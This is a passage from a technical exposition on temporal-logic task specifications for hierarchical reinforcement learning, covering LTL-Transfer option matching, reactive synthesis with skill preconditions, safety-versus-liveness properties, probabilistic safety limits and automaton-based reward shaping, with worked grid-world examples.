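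Closing a door or retraining the policy changes where the option succeeds, while a new formula changes only what the task permits. Writing a task's prohibitions into the initiation set I therefore means rewriting I for the next task. Whether the task permits an option to start in a cell also depends on the option's policy, since an option that left B2 through A2 could safely start in B2.

Some systems make I equal to the precondition. *PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) combines a symbolic planner with reinforcement learning. The planner produces a sequence of transitions between symbolic states, and each transition becomes an option that may start only in the transition's first state and stops in its second. In one example, an agent on a 20 × 20 grid has to activate a door and then push it open. The planner's rules allow the agent to activate the door from the neighbouring cell, but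 they leave out how hard to grip the knob and which way to turn it. The option can therefore fail even though its precondition is true. The agent learns these details from rewards, and the planner uses the learned reward estimates to look for a better plan.

Quartey describes a similar gap for robot arms. A planner's model of "pick up the book" might require a free gripper and a reachable book, while the skill that performs the action has its own start and stop conditions. A motion planner may still find no suitable grasp or collision-free path, and the robot may then need a different plan.

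### Splitting policies into options

*Skill Transfer for Temporal Task Specification* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents LTL-Transfer, a method for an agent that has trained on a set of formulas and must satisfy a new one in the same environment without more training. Each option's initiation set contains every state. LTL-Transfer estimates an option's physical success from trial runs and compares guards to check whether the option is permitted. It uses no symbolic preconditions.

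The agent learns one policy for each automaton state of each training formula. LPOPL, the learning algorithm Liu and colleagues chose, shares a policy between tasks that have the same formula left to satisfy. A policy can leave its automaton state by several edges. In the task F axe ∧ F wood, for example, the robot may collect either object first, so its policy might go to the axe from some cells and to the wood from others.

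LTL-Transfer turns such a policy into several options, one for each edge out of the automaton state. All of them keep the same policy and the same self-loop guard e₁, but each has its own exit guard e₂. An option stops when a label breaks e₁. To find out which exit the policy takes from where, the program runs the policy N times from every state s and computes, for each exit,

f(s) = (number of runs from s that leave by e₂) / N.

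If 15 of 20 runs from a cell end at the axe, four end at the wood and one never leaves the automaton state, then f(s) is 0.75 for the axe option and 0.2 for the wood option. When neither the policy nor the movement is random, every run from a cell is the same, so f(s) is 0 or 1.

These trial runs take a lot of computation, since a 19 × 19 map has up to 361 starting cells for each policy. For the 2022 version of *LTL-Transfer*, the researchers spread the runs over many processors in a computing cluster. They need to do this only once for each environment, however many new formulas follow. In a continuous environment, a program cannot start a run from every state, so Liu and colleagues propose estimating f from samples.

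### Matching an option to a new task

Suppose the new task's automaton is in a state with self-loop guard g₁, and the robot needs to leave that state by an edge with exit guard g₂. Let g_fail be the guard on the edge to the failed state, and let sat(φ) mean that at least one label satisfies φ. Liu and colleagues give two conditions for deciding whether an option with guards e₁ and e₂ fits this edge.

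The Constrained condition is

¬sat(e₁ ∧ ¬g₁) ∧ ¬sat(e₂ ∧ ¬g₂).

Every label that keeps the option running must also keep the new automaton in its current state (e₁ must imply g₁), and every label that satisfies e₂ must take the automaton along the chosen edge (e₂ must imply g₂).

The Relaxed condition is

sat(e₁ ∧ g₁) ∧ sat(e₂ ∧ g₂) ∧ ¬sat(e₁ ∧ g_fail) ∧ ¬sat(e₂ ∧ g_fail) ∧ ¬sat(e₂ ∧ g₁).

Here the two self-loop guards need only share one label, and the two exit guards need only share one. The remaining clauses require that no label satisfying e₁ or e₂ can ruin the new task, and that every label satisfying e₂ moves the automaton out of its current state.

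For example, suppose the robot has trained on F axe and F wood, and the new task is

F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe),

which asks for wood but forbids touching it before the axe. No cell holds both objects. At the start, g₁ is ¬axe ∧ ¬wood, g₂ can be shortened to axe, and g_fail is wood ∧ ¬axe. The option trained on F axe has e₁ = ¬axe and e₂ = axe, because its training task did not mention wood.

| Clause of the Relaxed condition | Formula to check | Result |
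|---|---|---|
| sat(e₁ ∧ g₁) | ¬axe ∧ ¬wood | passes, the label ∅ satisfies it |
| sat(e₂ ∧ g₂) | axe | passes |
| ¬sat(e₁ ∧ g_fail) | ¬axe ∧ wood | **fails**, the label {wood} satisfies it |
| ¬sat(e₂ ∧ g_fail) | axe ∧ wood ∧ ¬axe | passes, no label satisfies it |
| ¬sat(e₂ ∧ g₁) | axe ∧ ¬axe ∧ ¬wood | passes, no label satisfies it |

The option also fails the Constrained condition, because {wood} satisfies e₁ but not g₁. The option trained on F wood cannot be used either, because its exit guard is wood. With no option for the first step, LTL-Transfer reports failure and the robot stays where it is. On Liu and colleagues' example map, running the learned axe policy anyway would take the robot across a wood cell and violate the task.

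The comparison uses only the guards, so the axe option would fail even on a map where its policy never went near wood. An option trained on ¬wood U axe would pass, because its self-loop guard is ¬axe ∧ ¬wood. An option trained to avoid both wood and grass until it reached the axe would also pass, because its self-loop guard, ¬axe ∧ ¬wood ∧ ¬grass, is stricter than the new task requires.

The new task F(axe ∧ F wood) only requires the robot to touch wood at some point after the axe, and the robot may also touch wood earlier. It can satisfy the task by running its axe option and then its wood option.

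An example in the appendix to *LTL-Transfer* shows how the two conditions differ. After training on five formulas, the robot was given a new task, to visit a workbench, grass and an axe in any order. One training formula was F grass ∧ F shelter ∧ F(wood ∧ X F workbench). The option for its first grass edge has the self-loop guard ¬grass ∧ ¬shelter ∧ ¬wood, which allows the robot to step on an axe. That step would change the state of the new task's automaton, so the option fails the Constrained condition. It passes the Relaxed condition because collecting the axe only completes part of the task early. Under the Constrained condition, no option matched any edge out of the start state, so the robot did not move. Under the Relaxed condition, every edge had a match, and the robot collected all three objects.

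For the Relaxed condition, the software counts the labels that satisfy a formula. For the Constrained condition, it compares the guards as strings, which is much faster but can fail to recognize that two differently written guards mean the same thing.

### Searching the automaton

When the agent receives a new formula, LTL-Transfer builds its automaton and proceeds as follows.

1. It deletes every edge that no option matches.
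2. It lists the remaining paths from the current automaton state to the accepting state, and collects the options that match the first edge of any of these paths.
3. It runs the option with the highest f(s) in the robot's current state.
4. If the automaton has changed state, it goes back to step 2. If not, it discards that option and runs the next best one.
5. If it runs out of options before the automaton accepts, it reports failure.

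If the labels are correct, every success the program reports is real, because it reports success only when the automaton accepts. The 2022 version of *LTL-Transfer* also claims that the search always ends. This is true only if every option ends, so a policy that walks in circles without breaking its guard would need a time limit.

The program looks only one edge ahead in step 3. Suppose the axe option has f(s) = 1 and the wood option has f(s) = 0.9, but no option for the next edge can succeed from the axe's cell. The program still chooses the axe option and gets stuck there. Running out of options was the main cause of failure under the Relaxed condition, according to the appendix to *LTL-Transfer*. Under the Constrained condition, the main cause was that no path to the accepting state remained after the first step.

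### Tests on unseen formulas

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four 19 × 19 maps inspired by the game Minecraft. Each cell was empty or held one of nine kinds of object, and an object's proposition became true when the agent entered its cell. They used five types of formula, with 50 training formulas and 100 unseen test formulas of each type.

| Type | How it places a before b | Can the agent ruin the task? |
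|---|---|---|
| Hard | ¬b U a | yes, by reaching b before a |
| Soft | F(a ∧ F b) | no |
| Strictly Soft | F(a ∧ X F b) | no |
| No Orders | no order, for example F a ∧ F b | no |
| Mixed | any of the three orderings above, chosen pair by pair | yes, if it includes a hard ordering |

After training on 50 Mixed formulas, LTL-Transfer with the Relaxed condition solved all 300 test tasks of the Soft, Strictly Soft and No Orders types. It solved over 95% of the Mixed tasks, and the Hard tasks were the most difficult. The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 90% on 100 challenging tasks. With the Constrained condition, success rates were much lower and all five types were about equally difficult.

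LTL-Transfer violated no specifications in its comparison with three baselines. Soft, Strictly Soft and No Orders specifications cannot be violated, because every mistake in those tasks can still be corrected. Only the Hard and Mixed results are therefore evidence that the matching conditions prevent violations.

One baseline was LPOPL without the splitting step. It can solve a new formula only if that formula is what remains of a training formula at some point, and it did not attempt any others. It therefore did worse than an agent that moved at random, which had 500 steps per task in the 2022 version of *LTL-Transfer*, far more than the tasks usually need.

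The third baseline, LTL2Action, uses a neural network that takes the formula as input. It performed almost perfectly on the three task types that an agent cannot irreversibly fail, but it solved fewer Hard and Mixed tasks than LTL-Transfer and violated specifications about as often as the random agent. It was trained on the same formulas as LTL-Transfer, which is a small set for such a network. LTL-Transfer also had an advantage on violations because it can decline a task. Liu and colleagues suggest that LTL2Action may act almost at random when a task is infeasible.

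### The role of deterministic movement

Moves in the 2022 version of *LTL-Transfer* were deterministic, which helps explain its record of no violations. If an option has f(s) = 1 in this setting, its policy will take the same route as in the trial runs. Every label on the way satisfies e₁, and the last one satisfies e₂. The Relaxed condition guarantees that none of these labels can make the task fail, and the Constrained condition guarantees the same through the implications.

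On a slippery map, the robot can leave by an exit that neither condition covers. For example, an option with e₁ = ¬axe ∧ ¬wood and e₂ = axe stops if the robot slips into a wood cell, because the cell's label violates e₁. The label does not satisfy e₂ either, and the new task has already failed. If f(s) is 0.9, the remaining 0.1 covers every other outcome, and f does not distinguish harmless outcomes from violations. The program also sets no minimum for f(s), so it will run an option with a poor chance of success if no better one is available.

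If the robot takes five steps beside the wood, with a 10% chance of slipping into it at each step, it gets past without a violation only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Liu and colleagues raised the probability of a slip from 0 to 0.4 and saw the success rate fall by only 3%. They claim in their conclusion that no run violated a constraint in either deterministic or slippery environments. However, they report only success rates for the slippery maps, so readers cannot check whether any failed runs broke a constraint.

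### Tests on a robot

The researchers also used LTL-Transfer to direct Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in an indoor space divided into 31 cells. Spot trained on 20 tasks and then received 100 new ones. It carried out 50 of these, and the appendix to *LTL-Transfer* lists all 50 as successes. They included visiting several places in a set order and delivering a book and a juice bottle.

The learned options covered only navigation, while existing software handled motion planning and grasping. The robot put an object down at a desk or couch only if it had picked one up earlier. The system therefore used one symbolic precondition, but outside the learned options.

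The 2022 version of *LTL-Transfer* included tasks that the robot Spot was supposed to decline. Spot was trained to go to desk A only after the book, and to go to desk B only after the juice. One new task required visiting the book, desk A, the juice and desk B in exactly that order. Spot had an option for reaching the book, with the self-loop guard ¬desk_A ∧ ¬book, but this guard allowed it to pass through the juice's cell too early, so it correctly declined the task. Spot could deliver the book and then the juice when the formula did not forbid visiting places early.

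### Start conditions inside the formula

LTL-Transfer determines whether an option may start by looking at one automaton edge at a time. Reactive synthesis instead puts the rules for starting skills into the same LTL formula as the task. Before the robot moves, it tries to compute a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. If no such strategy exists, the formula is unrealizable.

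*Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (Pacheck and Kress-Gazit, 2022) uses a fragment of LTL called GR(1). Its formulas have the form "assumptions about the environment imply requirements on the robot". Each side can contain an initial condition, rules for every step, and goals of the form G F p, which mean that p must come true again and again. Some propositions describe the world or signals from a user. For each skill k, the proposition runₖ is true while the robot runs k.

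Two formulas control each skill. Let preₖ be true in the states where skill k may begin. Let midₖ be true when skill k is running and the next state is an intermediate state of that run. The formulas are

choose: G( ¬(X preₖ ∨ midₖ) → ¬X runₖ )

continue: G( midₖ → X runₖ ).

Under the "choose" formula, the robot may run a skill at the next step only if the skill's precondition, preₖ, will hold then or the skill is already partway through. The formula never requires the robot to start the skill. Under the "continue" formula, the robot must keep running a skill that has reached an intermediate state. The corresponding option's initiation set I contains the states where preₖ is true, and its termination probability β is 0 until the skill reaches one of its final states.

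Pacheck and Kress-Gazit illustrate this on nine squares in a 3 × 3 grid. One skill takes the robot from the lower left to the upper right, and another takes it back. The first skill always follows the same route:

lower left → lower middle → lower right → middle right → upper right.

The robot must repeatedly visit the upper right and lower left corners and never enter the lower right corner. It starts in the lower left corner, where the first skill's precondition is true. The skill would reach its goal, but running it would violate the task because the "continue" formula requires the robot to pass through the lower right corner. The synthesis program therefore finds the task unrealizable.

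A description of only the skill's start and end would miss this problem. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit mention a table-setting robot that should never carry a drink over electronics. The robot's start and end positions may both be safe even though the drink passes over a laptop. Including the intermediate states also helps with goals, since a skill can satisfy a goal partway through its run.

The "continue" formula prevents the interruptions that would help when a delivery is cancelled. Splitting the desk skill into several shorter ones would give the robot more chances to respond, but each would need its own precondition and description of what happens while it runs.

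### Getting preconditions from sensor data

Writing preₖ by hand is difficult when the robot perceives the world through cameras and joint sensors. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (Pacheck, James and colleagues, 2021) derives it from sensor data about the robot's skills.

The method first identifies which variables affect whether a skill can run. Lifting a block, for example, may depend on the block's position but not on the position of a vial across the table. A classifier then learns which values of the relevant variables belong to the skill's precondition set.

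The program derives the symbols from the skills' effects. It collects the states that follow a skill and fits a probability distribution to the variables the skill changed. The resulting symbol is true for values within five standard deviations of the mean. If two symbols have nearly the same distribution, the program merges them. If a skill has different effects when it starts from different preconditions, the program divides it into separate skills, much as LTL-Transfer divides a policy by its exits.

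Finally, the program looks for combinations of symbols that lie entirely inside the precondition set. If p₁ and p₂ are the only two such combinations for skill k, the formula is

G( ¬(X p₁ ∨ X p₂) → ¬X runₖ ).

Learned information about where the skill works thus becomes a symbolic precondition. The translation is cautious because it rules out the skill for any combination that lies only partly inside the set, even though the skill would work from some of that combination's states. However, if the classifier wrongly includes a state where the skill fails, the strategy may still start the skill there.

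Pacheck and colleagues demonstrated the method on a Baxter robot that moved blocks and pushed plates, and on a Kinova arm that handled vials, using raw images for some of the input. Their formulas describe only what is true before and after a skill. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit fill in the states between by running each skill several times and recording the symbolic states it passes through. If an intermediate state never occurs in those runs, it is missing from the formula, and the synthesis program cannot check it against the task.

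### Repairing a task with new skills

When no strategy exists, the methods in both papers search for changes to the robot's skills and leave the user's task unchanged. Pacheck and colleagues compare two ways of finding these changes.

The first method uses a counter-strategy, a plan for the environment that makes the robot fail. It finds points in this plan where the robot has no valid move and takes the preconditions of the skills that led there. It combines these preconditions with new effects to make candidate skills, then runs synthesis again with each candidate. The user receives every candidate that makes the task possible and can choose the one that seems easiest to build. To limit the number of candidates, the method reuses existing preconditions and changes only sets of variables that some existing skill already changes. It can therefore miss a repair, although it found at least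 one for every task in the demonstrations.

The second method starts from the states in which the robot can already be sure of success, and changes existing skills so that they lead there. It may add preconditions to a skill so that it can start in more states, or remove some of the skill's possible outcomes.

An added precondition or a removed outcome is only a proposal until a robot can perform the changed skill. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit therefore alternate between proposing a change and trying to produce it. On the nine squares, one proposal sends the first skill through the centre:

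lower left → lower middle → centre → middle right → upper right.

The precondition is still true in the lower left corner and the skill still ends in the upper right, but the run no longer enters the forbidden square, so the task now permits a start that it previously ruled out.

A neural network produces the new route by adjusting a demonstrated movement. Its training penalises violations of the LTL constraints and distance from the original movement. If the robot cannot carry out the proposed change, the program adds a constraint that rules out that transition, such as a direct move from the centre to the upper right, and searches again. The user can also limit what the repair may change. The repair happens before the robot starts the task, and the original skills remain available. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit demonstrated the process on a Baxter robot and a wheeled Clearpath Jackal.

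Removing even a rare outcome can change whether a skill may start. Suppose a grasping skill drops a vial once in a hundred attempts, and the task forbids dropping it. LTL-Transfer would estimate f(s) = 0.99 and could run the skill. Reactive synthesis would rule the skill out, because it assumes that the worst possible outcome may occur every time. The robot would then need another way to complete the task, or a modified grasp that cannot drop the vial.

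## What it means for behaviour to be safe

A formula that forbids dropping a vial determines which traces are violations. People still have to decide how often the robot may violate the formula and how to weigh a violation against the time the robot saves.

### Safety, liveness and the decomposition

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set P of infinite traces, and extends any run that ends by repeating its final state forever. As with the safety formulas defined earlier, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a bad prefix. P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation in P, so a liveness property has no bad prefixes. Informally, a safety property rules out some bad event and a liveness property requires some good one. The bad event must happen at an identifiable moment, but the good one may be spread over the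 whole run, as when a process has to make progress infinitely often.

Liveness also differs from co-safety. F desk is both live and co-safe. G F desk, which requires the robot to keep returning to the desk forever, is live but not co-safe, because no finite trace can confirm it. The formula "desk", which requires the robot to start at the desk, is co-safe but not live, because the robot cannot correct a wrong start.

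Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety property S contains every trace that has no bad prefix for P, and the liveness property L contains every trace in P plus every trace that has a bad prefix.

1. S ∩ L = P. A trace in S has no bad prefix, so it can belong to L only by belonging to P. Conversely, every trace in P belongs to both sets.
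2. S is a safety property. A trace outside S has a bad prefix, and every continuation of that prefix is outside S too.
3. L is a liveness property. If a finite trace has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, it is itself a bad prefix, so all its continuations are in L.

Their own proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties the dense ones.

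For the delivery task F(book ∧ F desk) ∧ G ¬water, read over infinite traces, the safety part S is G ¬water and the liveness part L is F(book ∧ F desk) ∨ F water. Most people would write L without "∨ F water". Either version of L has the same intersection with S, so a property can have more than one decomposition.

Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove a safety property, one finds a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, such as "the robot is on a dry cell". To prove a liveness property, one finds a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of moves left to the desk.

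A robot can satisfy G ¬water by never leaving A3, so the safety part alone does not ensure that the robot delivers the book. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) reports the same problem on a small drone. With its policy corrected for safety alone, the drone stayed safe but failed the full specification. It satisfied the specification once they corrected the policy for the whole formula.

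### Five requirements and their classes

To classify a formula, one looks for its bad prefixes and for violations that have none.

| Requirement | Bad prefix | Violation without a bad prefix | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬water | any finite trace containing water | none | safety |
| ¬desk U book | desk before any book | neither desk nor book, forever | neither |
| G(request → F answer) | none | a request with no answer, ever | liveness |
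| every request answered within five steps | a request and five further steps, all without an answer | none | safety |
| G(book → G ¬water) | book, then water at any later time | none | safety |

The formula ¬desk U book combines an ordering rule with a promise. The ordering rule forbids the desk before the book:

(¬desk U book) ∨ G ¬desk.

The promise is F book, which means that book must eventually be true. A program that monitors the trace can report a visit to the desk in the wrong order, but it can never establish that a slow robot has broken the promise. The program can confirm success because the whole formula is co-safe.

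These verdicts assume that any sequence of labels is possible. In a real building, the robot might go through a one-way door and no longer be able to reach the book. It would then certainly break the promise, although its trace would contain no bad prefix.

The syntactic test for safety given earlier allowed only X and G. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider test, which accepts any formula that contains no U or F once all negations stand directly in front of propositions. This test also allows the operator R ("release"). φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first position where φ holds, or forever if φ never holds. The ordering rule can be written as book R (¬desk ∨ book), which passes the test. Every safety property that LTL can express can be written as a formula that passes.

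No finite run can violate the rule "every request is eventually answered", because any finite trace can continue with an answer and no further requests. The rule is therefore not a safety rule, even though its formula begins with G. No finite run can confirm it either, since another request may always arrive. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) point out that "eventually" sets no limit on the wait, although designers usually have some limit in mind. They propose adding an operator to LTL that requires the wait to have a limit.

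Without a time limit, a learning agent may put off its task. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an agent must eventually reach a particular state, but earns a reward of 10 for each action it takes in its current state. Waiting longer always raises its return, but waiting forever violates the formula, so no strategy with finite memory is optimal.

So and colleagues show that delay can occur even when waiting brings no reward. In their example, the agent can reach its goal in one step from anywhere. A policy scores 1 if it ever reaches the goal and 0 if it never does, so the best achievable score is still 1 after waiting another step. An agent that chooses any action with the highest value may therefore wait forever. They prevent this by adding a timer and having the policy achieve the best score as quickly as possible.

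A deadline turns the promise about requests into a safety property:

G(request → (answer ∨ X answer ∨ … ∨ X X X X X answer)).

This formula uses only X and G, and a request followed by five more steps without an answer is a bad prefix. A task automaton for it needs seven states: one for no open request, five for the number of steps left to answer the oldest open request, and one for failure. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes this shift towards safety to the fact that time always moves on, so the fifth step is always reached.

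The last formula in the table, G(book → G ¬water), allows the robot to walk through water until it has the book, but not afterwards. B3 is therefore legal in one automaton state and forbidden in another, so a fixed list of forbidden cells cannot express the rule.

Cimatti and colleagues cite a theorem that any safety property expressible in LTL can be written as G α, where α refers only to the present and the past. Here α is "if the robot is in water, it has never had the book". The task automaton records as much of the past as is needed to evaluate α. Any LTL safety formula can therefore become a ban on entering the "failed" state of the product process, even if the rule changes along the way.

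### Four readings of one formula

Suppose a robot has to reach the desk, and the formula is G ¬water. A shortcut takes four steps and has a 10% chance of touching water. A detour takes 12 steps and never touches water. Let V be the event that the robot violates the formula, W the number of steps it spends in water, and κ the penalty for a violation, measured in steps.

| Reading | Condition | Verdict on the shortcut |
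|---|---|---|
| Never violate | Pr(V) = 0 | rules it out |
| Violate with probability at most δ | Pr(V) ≤ δ | rules it out for δ = 1%, allows it for δ = 10% |
| Keep the expected cost low | E[W] ≤ d | depends on how long the robot stays in the water |
| Pay a fixed price | minimise E[steps] + κ · Pr(V) | takes it whenever κ is below 80 |

The shortcut's average cost is 4 + 0.1κ and the detour's is 12, so the shortcut has the lower average cost when κ is below the threshold of 80. If κ is 50, the robot takes the shortcut at an average cost of 9. A 1% limit rules out the shortcut for any value of κ.

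The effect of a penalty also depends on everything else in the reward. If the delivery becomes urgent and each step carries a penalty of 2, the threshold rises to 160. The robot then takes the shortcut despite a penalty of 100, which used to keep it on the detour. So and colleagues explain that when rewards and costs are added together, the best trajectory may have a high cost if it also earns a high reward, so practitioners adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. Wen and colleagues keep safety rules separate from the reward. For example, an autonomous car must never run a red light, and the reward expresses preferences only among the behaviours that obey this rule.

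A penalty has an advantage over a limit when no route is safe enough. Suppose the detour has a 2% chance of touching water. A 1% limit rules out both routes and gives no reason to prefer either. With a penalty of κ for touching water, the robot chooses the detour once κ exceeds 100, because the detour's total of 12 + 0.02κ is then smaller than the other route's 4 + 0.1κ. Declining the delivery may be the right response if it is optional, but if a patient is waiting for the medicine, someone has to choose between the two routes.

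In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, no possible run violates a safety formula exactly when the probability of a violation is 0. This is because any violation is detectable after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. The two conditions can differ for a liveness formula such as "the coin eventually lands heads". If a robot tosses a fair coin until it gets heads, an endless run of tails violates the formula and is possible, but has probability 0.

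Behaviour can count as safe if the probability of a violation over a given time span is at most δ. The time span matters because a risk of 0.1% per step satisfies a 2% limit over 12 steps but leads to a violation in about 63% of 1,000-step runs. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (Rens, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses a logic that specifies both the probability and the time span. In its notation, P≥0.99 G≤12 ¬water means that the robot stays out of the water for 12 steps with probability at least 99%.

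The 1% limit also applies to a policy as a whole, so a robot could meet it by taking the shortcut at random on one trip in ten. It would touch water with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and average 11.2 steps per trip. No fixed penalty for touching water singles out this policy, because the shortcut scores better at any penalty below 80, worse at any penalty above 80, and at exactly 80 every mixture of the two routes scores the same.

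*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent randomly enters one of two equally likely branches. Each branch offers an action that certainly leads to a bad state. If the probability of reaching a bad state may be at most 50%, the agent may plan to take the dangerous action in either branch, but not in both. Whether the action is acceptable in one branch therefore depends on what the agent would have done in the other. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces dangerous actions, and the paper uses this example to prove that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

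Safe behaviour can also mean behaviour with a low expected cost, which weighs the chance of a violation by its size. Suppose one path has a 10% chance of a single wet step, and another has a 1% chance of a fall into a ditch that takes 30 wet steps to leave. The expected numbers of wet steps are 0.1 and 0.3. A limit of 0.2 on the expected cost allows only the first path, while a limit of 5% on the probability of a violation allows only the second. If only the first wet step has a cost, and that cost is 1, the expected cost equals the probability of a violation, Pr(V). Araki and colleagues also express safety as a cost in their Logical Options Framework.

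The average cost per step over an endless run is harder to check than a maximum. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) compares the two using the time a system takes to answer requests. Finitely many observations can show that the longest wait exceeds five clock ticks, but not that the average wait does, because later answers can always bring the average back down.

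### From one option to the whole task

Suppose a task takes 20 options, and each has an independent 1% chance of violating the formula. The chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

To keep the total chance of a violation at 1% over 20 options, each option would need a limit of about 0.05%. The total grows with the number of options the meta-policy runs, so a patrol of 500 options, each with an independent 1% chance of a violation, has a 99% chance of at least one.

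Failures may not be independent, since the same wet floor can affect several options. If each option's limit holds in every state where it might start, whatever happened before, the total risk is still at most 18%. If the limit is only an average over typical starting states, the total can reach 20%, the sum of the twenty 1% risks. The total would be 1% if all the failures happened in the same runs. Expected costs add up whether or not the failures are related, so twenty options with 0.01 expected violations each give 0.2 in total.

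The whole task has zero risk if every option has zero risk from the automaton state in which it starts. Testing each option separately against the formula is not enough. For example, the changing rule G(book → G ¬water) forbids water once the robot has the book. Suppose one option fetches the book along a dry route, and another reaches the desk through the water. Each option's trace satisfies the formula on its own, because neither contains both book and water. If the robot runs them in that order, it violates the formula by carrying the book through the water.

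Deadlines cause the same problem. A four-step option cannot break a five-step deadline on its own, but when two such options run in sequence, a request made early in the first can remain unanswered past its deadline in the second. On the product process, the second option starts in an automaton state that records the open request, so the option's policy can take the remaining time into account.

### Safety as low variability

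Some methods define safety without a logical formula. *Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021) calls behaviour safe if it avoids states where the outcomes of actions are highly uncertain. It builds on the option-critic, a 2017 method that learns the policies and termination conditions of options directly from reward, without subgoals.

Their measure uses the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got after one step:

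δ = r + γ U(s′, o) − Q(s, o, a).

Here U(s′, o) is the value of arriving in s′ while running option o, which may continue or stop there. This δ is unrelated to the probability limit above. Once learning has converged, its average is zero, so its variance is E[δ²]. Jain and colleagues maximise

Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ · E[δ²],

where s₀ and o₀ are the starting state and option, and the weight ψ sets how strongly the agent avoids surprises. The extra term changes the options' policies, but not the rule for learning when they stop.

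They tested this on a grid of four rooms with a patch of "frozen" cells. Entering an ordinary cell gave a reward of 0 and reaching the goal gave 50. Entering a frozen cell gave a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 15, so an agent that maximized only its average reward had no reason to avoid the patch. With ψ = 0, agents used the frozen hallway as often as the other one. With ψ = 0.1, they mostly took the other hallway, and their returns varied less.

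The method also raised scores in three Atari games when ψ was set to its best value for each game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the average score rose from 2,285 to 2,711 and its standard deviation fell from 757 to 599. In Q\*bert, the score rose from 16,881 to 17,642 with ψ = 0.05, but fell to 298 with ψ = 0.25 because the agents were too averse to surprise and explored too little.

Measuring variability can find hazards that nobody has named. It needed no proposition, labelling function or formula for the frozen cells, whereas G ¬water does not cover ice. Variability is also a matter of degree, while under a formula one wet step and a flood are the same violation.

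But variance can be low when harm is certain. Suppose touching water lowers the return by 50 and happens with probability p. If a choice's outcome is known after one step, the variance is p(1 − p) · 50², which is zero when p = 1.

| Route | Chance of touching water | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| dry detour | 0% | 0 |
| shortcut | 10% | 225 |
| flooded path | 90% | 225 |
| ford | 100% | 0 |

The variance term does not distinguish the ford from the dry detour, or the flooded path from the shortcut. The ford does worse only on average return, and only because someone attached a penalty to water. If water carried no penalty, the agent could walk through it on every trip without affecting either term. The variance term would also steer the agent away from a harmless cell that gave a reward of 0 or 20 at random. It cannot express a requirement that depends on the order of events, such as staying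 dry only after fetching the book, unless the rewards and the state already include that history.

Jain and colleagues suggest that if every part of a hierarchy respects the safety conditions, the whole hierarchy will automatically be safe. This holds for a zero-risk rule on the product process, but variability accumulates across options, much as small risks do. If 20 options have independent outcomes with equal variance, the standard deviation of their undiscounted total is about 4.5 (√20) times that of one option. In the four-rooms grid, each learned option avoided the frozen patch only in some places, and the agent's route also depended on which option the meta-policy chose in each room.

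## Training option policies from formulas

Rules for starting and stopping an option are of little use until the agent has learned what to do in between. The task's formula can provide the rewards for this learning, because its automaton shows when the agent has made progress, finished or failed.

### From a label to a reward

In the product process, taking action a in the pair ⟨s, q⟩ moves the environment to s′ and then the automaton to q′ = δ(q, L(s′)). During training, the agent also receives a reward r for the move from q to q′, for example 1 for entering the accepting state and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm then updates its value for action a in ⟨s, q⟩.

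In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action, the update is

Q(⟨s, q⟩, a) ← Q(⟨s, q⟩, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(⟨s′, q′⟩, a′) − Q(⟨s, q⟩, a) ].

If q′ is "delivered" or "failed", no further reward can follow, so the term with γ drops out.

After training, the values for one automaton state define a policy that takes the highest-valued action in each cell. This policy and the automaton's rule for stopping together form an option. In the delivery example, the values for the state "nothing fetched" define the book option, and those for "book fetched" define the desk option.

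In a long task, the agent may wander for a long time before it first reaches the accepting state. A reward for progress gives it earlier feedback, but can change which route is best. Suppose there are two copies of the book. The nearer copy is two moves away and then ten moves from the desk. The farther copy is five moves away and then three from the desk. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Reward | Nearer copy, 12 moves | Farther copy, 8 moves |
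|---|---|---|
| 1 on delivery | 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 |
| 1 for the book and 1 on delivery | 0.9 + 0.9¹¹ ≈ 1.21 | 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁷ ≈ 1.13 |

The extra reward makes the longer route look better. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each automaton state q a number Φ(q), which is 0 for the start state and the states that end the episode, and adds γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) to the reward at each step. If Φ is 0.5 for "book fetched", the agent gains 0.45 when it picks up the book, loses 0.05 on each step while carrying it, and loses 0.5 on delivery. The discounted sum of these amounts is zero on both routes, so their returns are still 0.31 and 0.48.

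### One move, several updates

The robot's next cell depends on its current cell and action, not on the automaton state, so a program can use a single move to work out what would have happened in every automaton state. For example, if a robot that has fetched nothing moves down from A5 into the desk cell, B5, the program can also work out the result of the same move from any other automaton state.

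| Automaton state before the move | Automaton state after it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| nothing fetched (the actual state) | nothing fetched | 0 |
| book fetched | delivered | 1 |

The program makes both updates, so the robot starts learning the desk option before it has ever held the book. If all values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value of moving down in ⟨A5, book fetched⟩ rises to 0.5. If the robot later moves from A4 to A5, the value of moving right in ⟨A4, book fetched⟩ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

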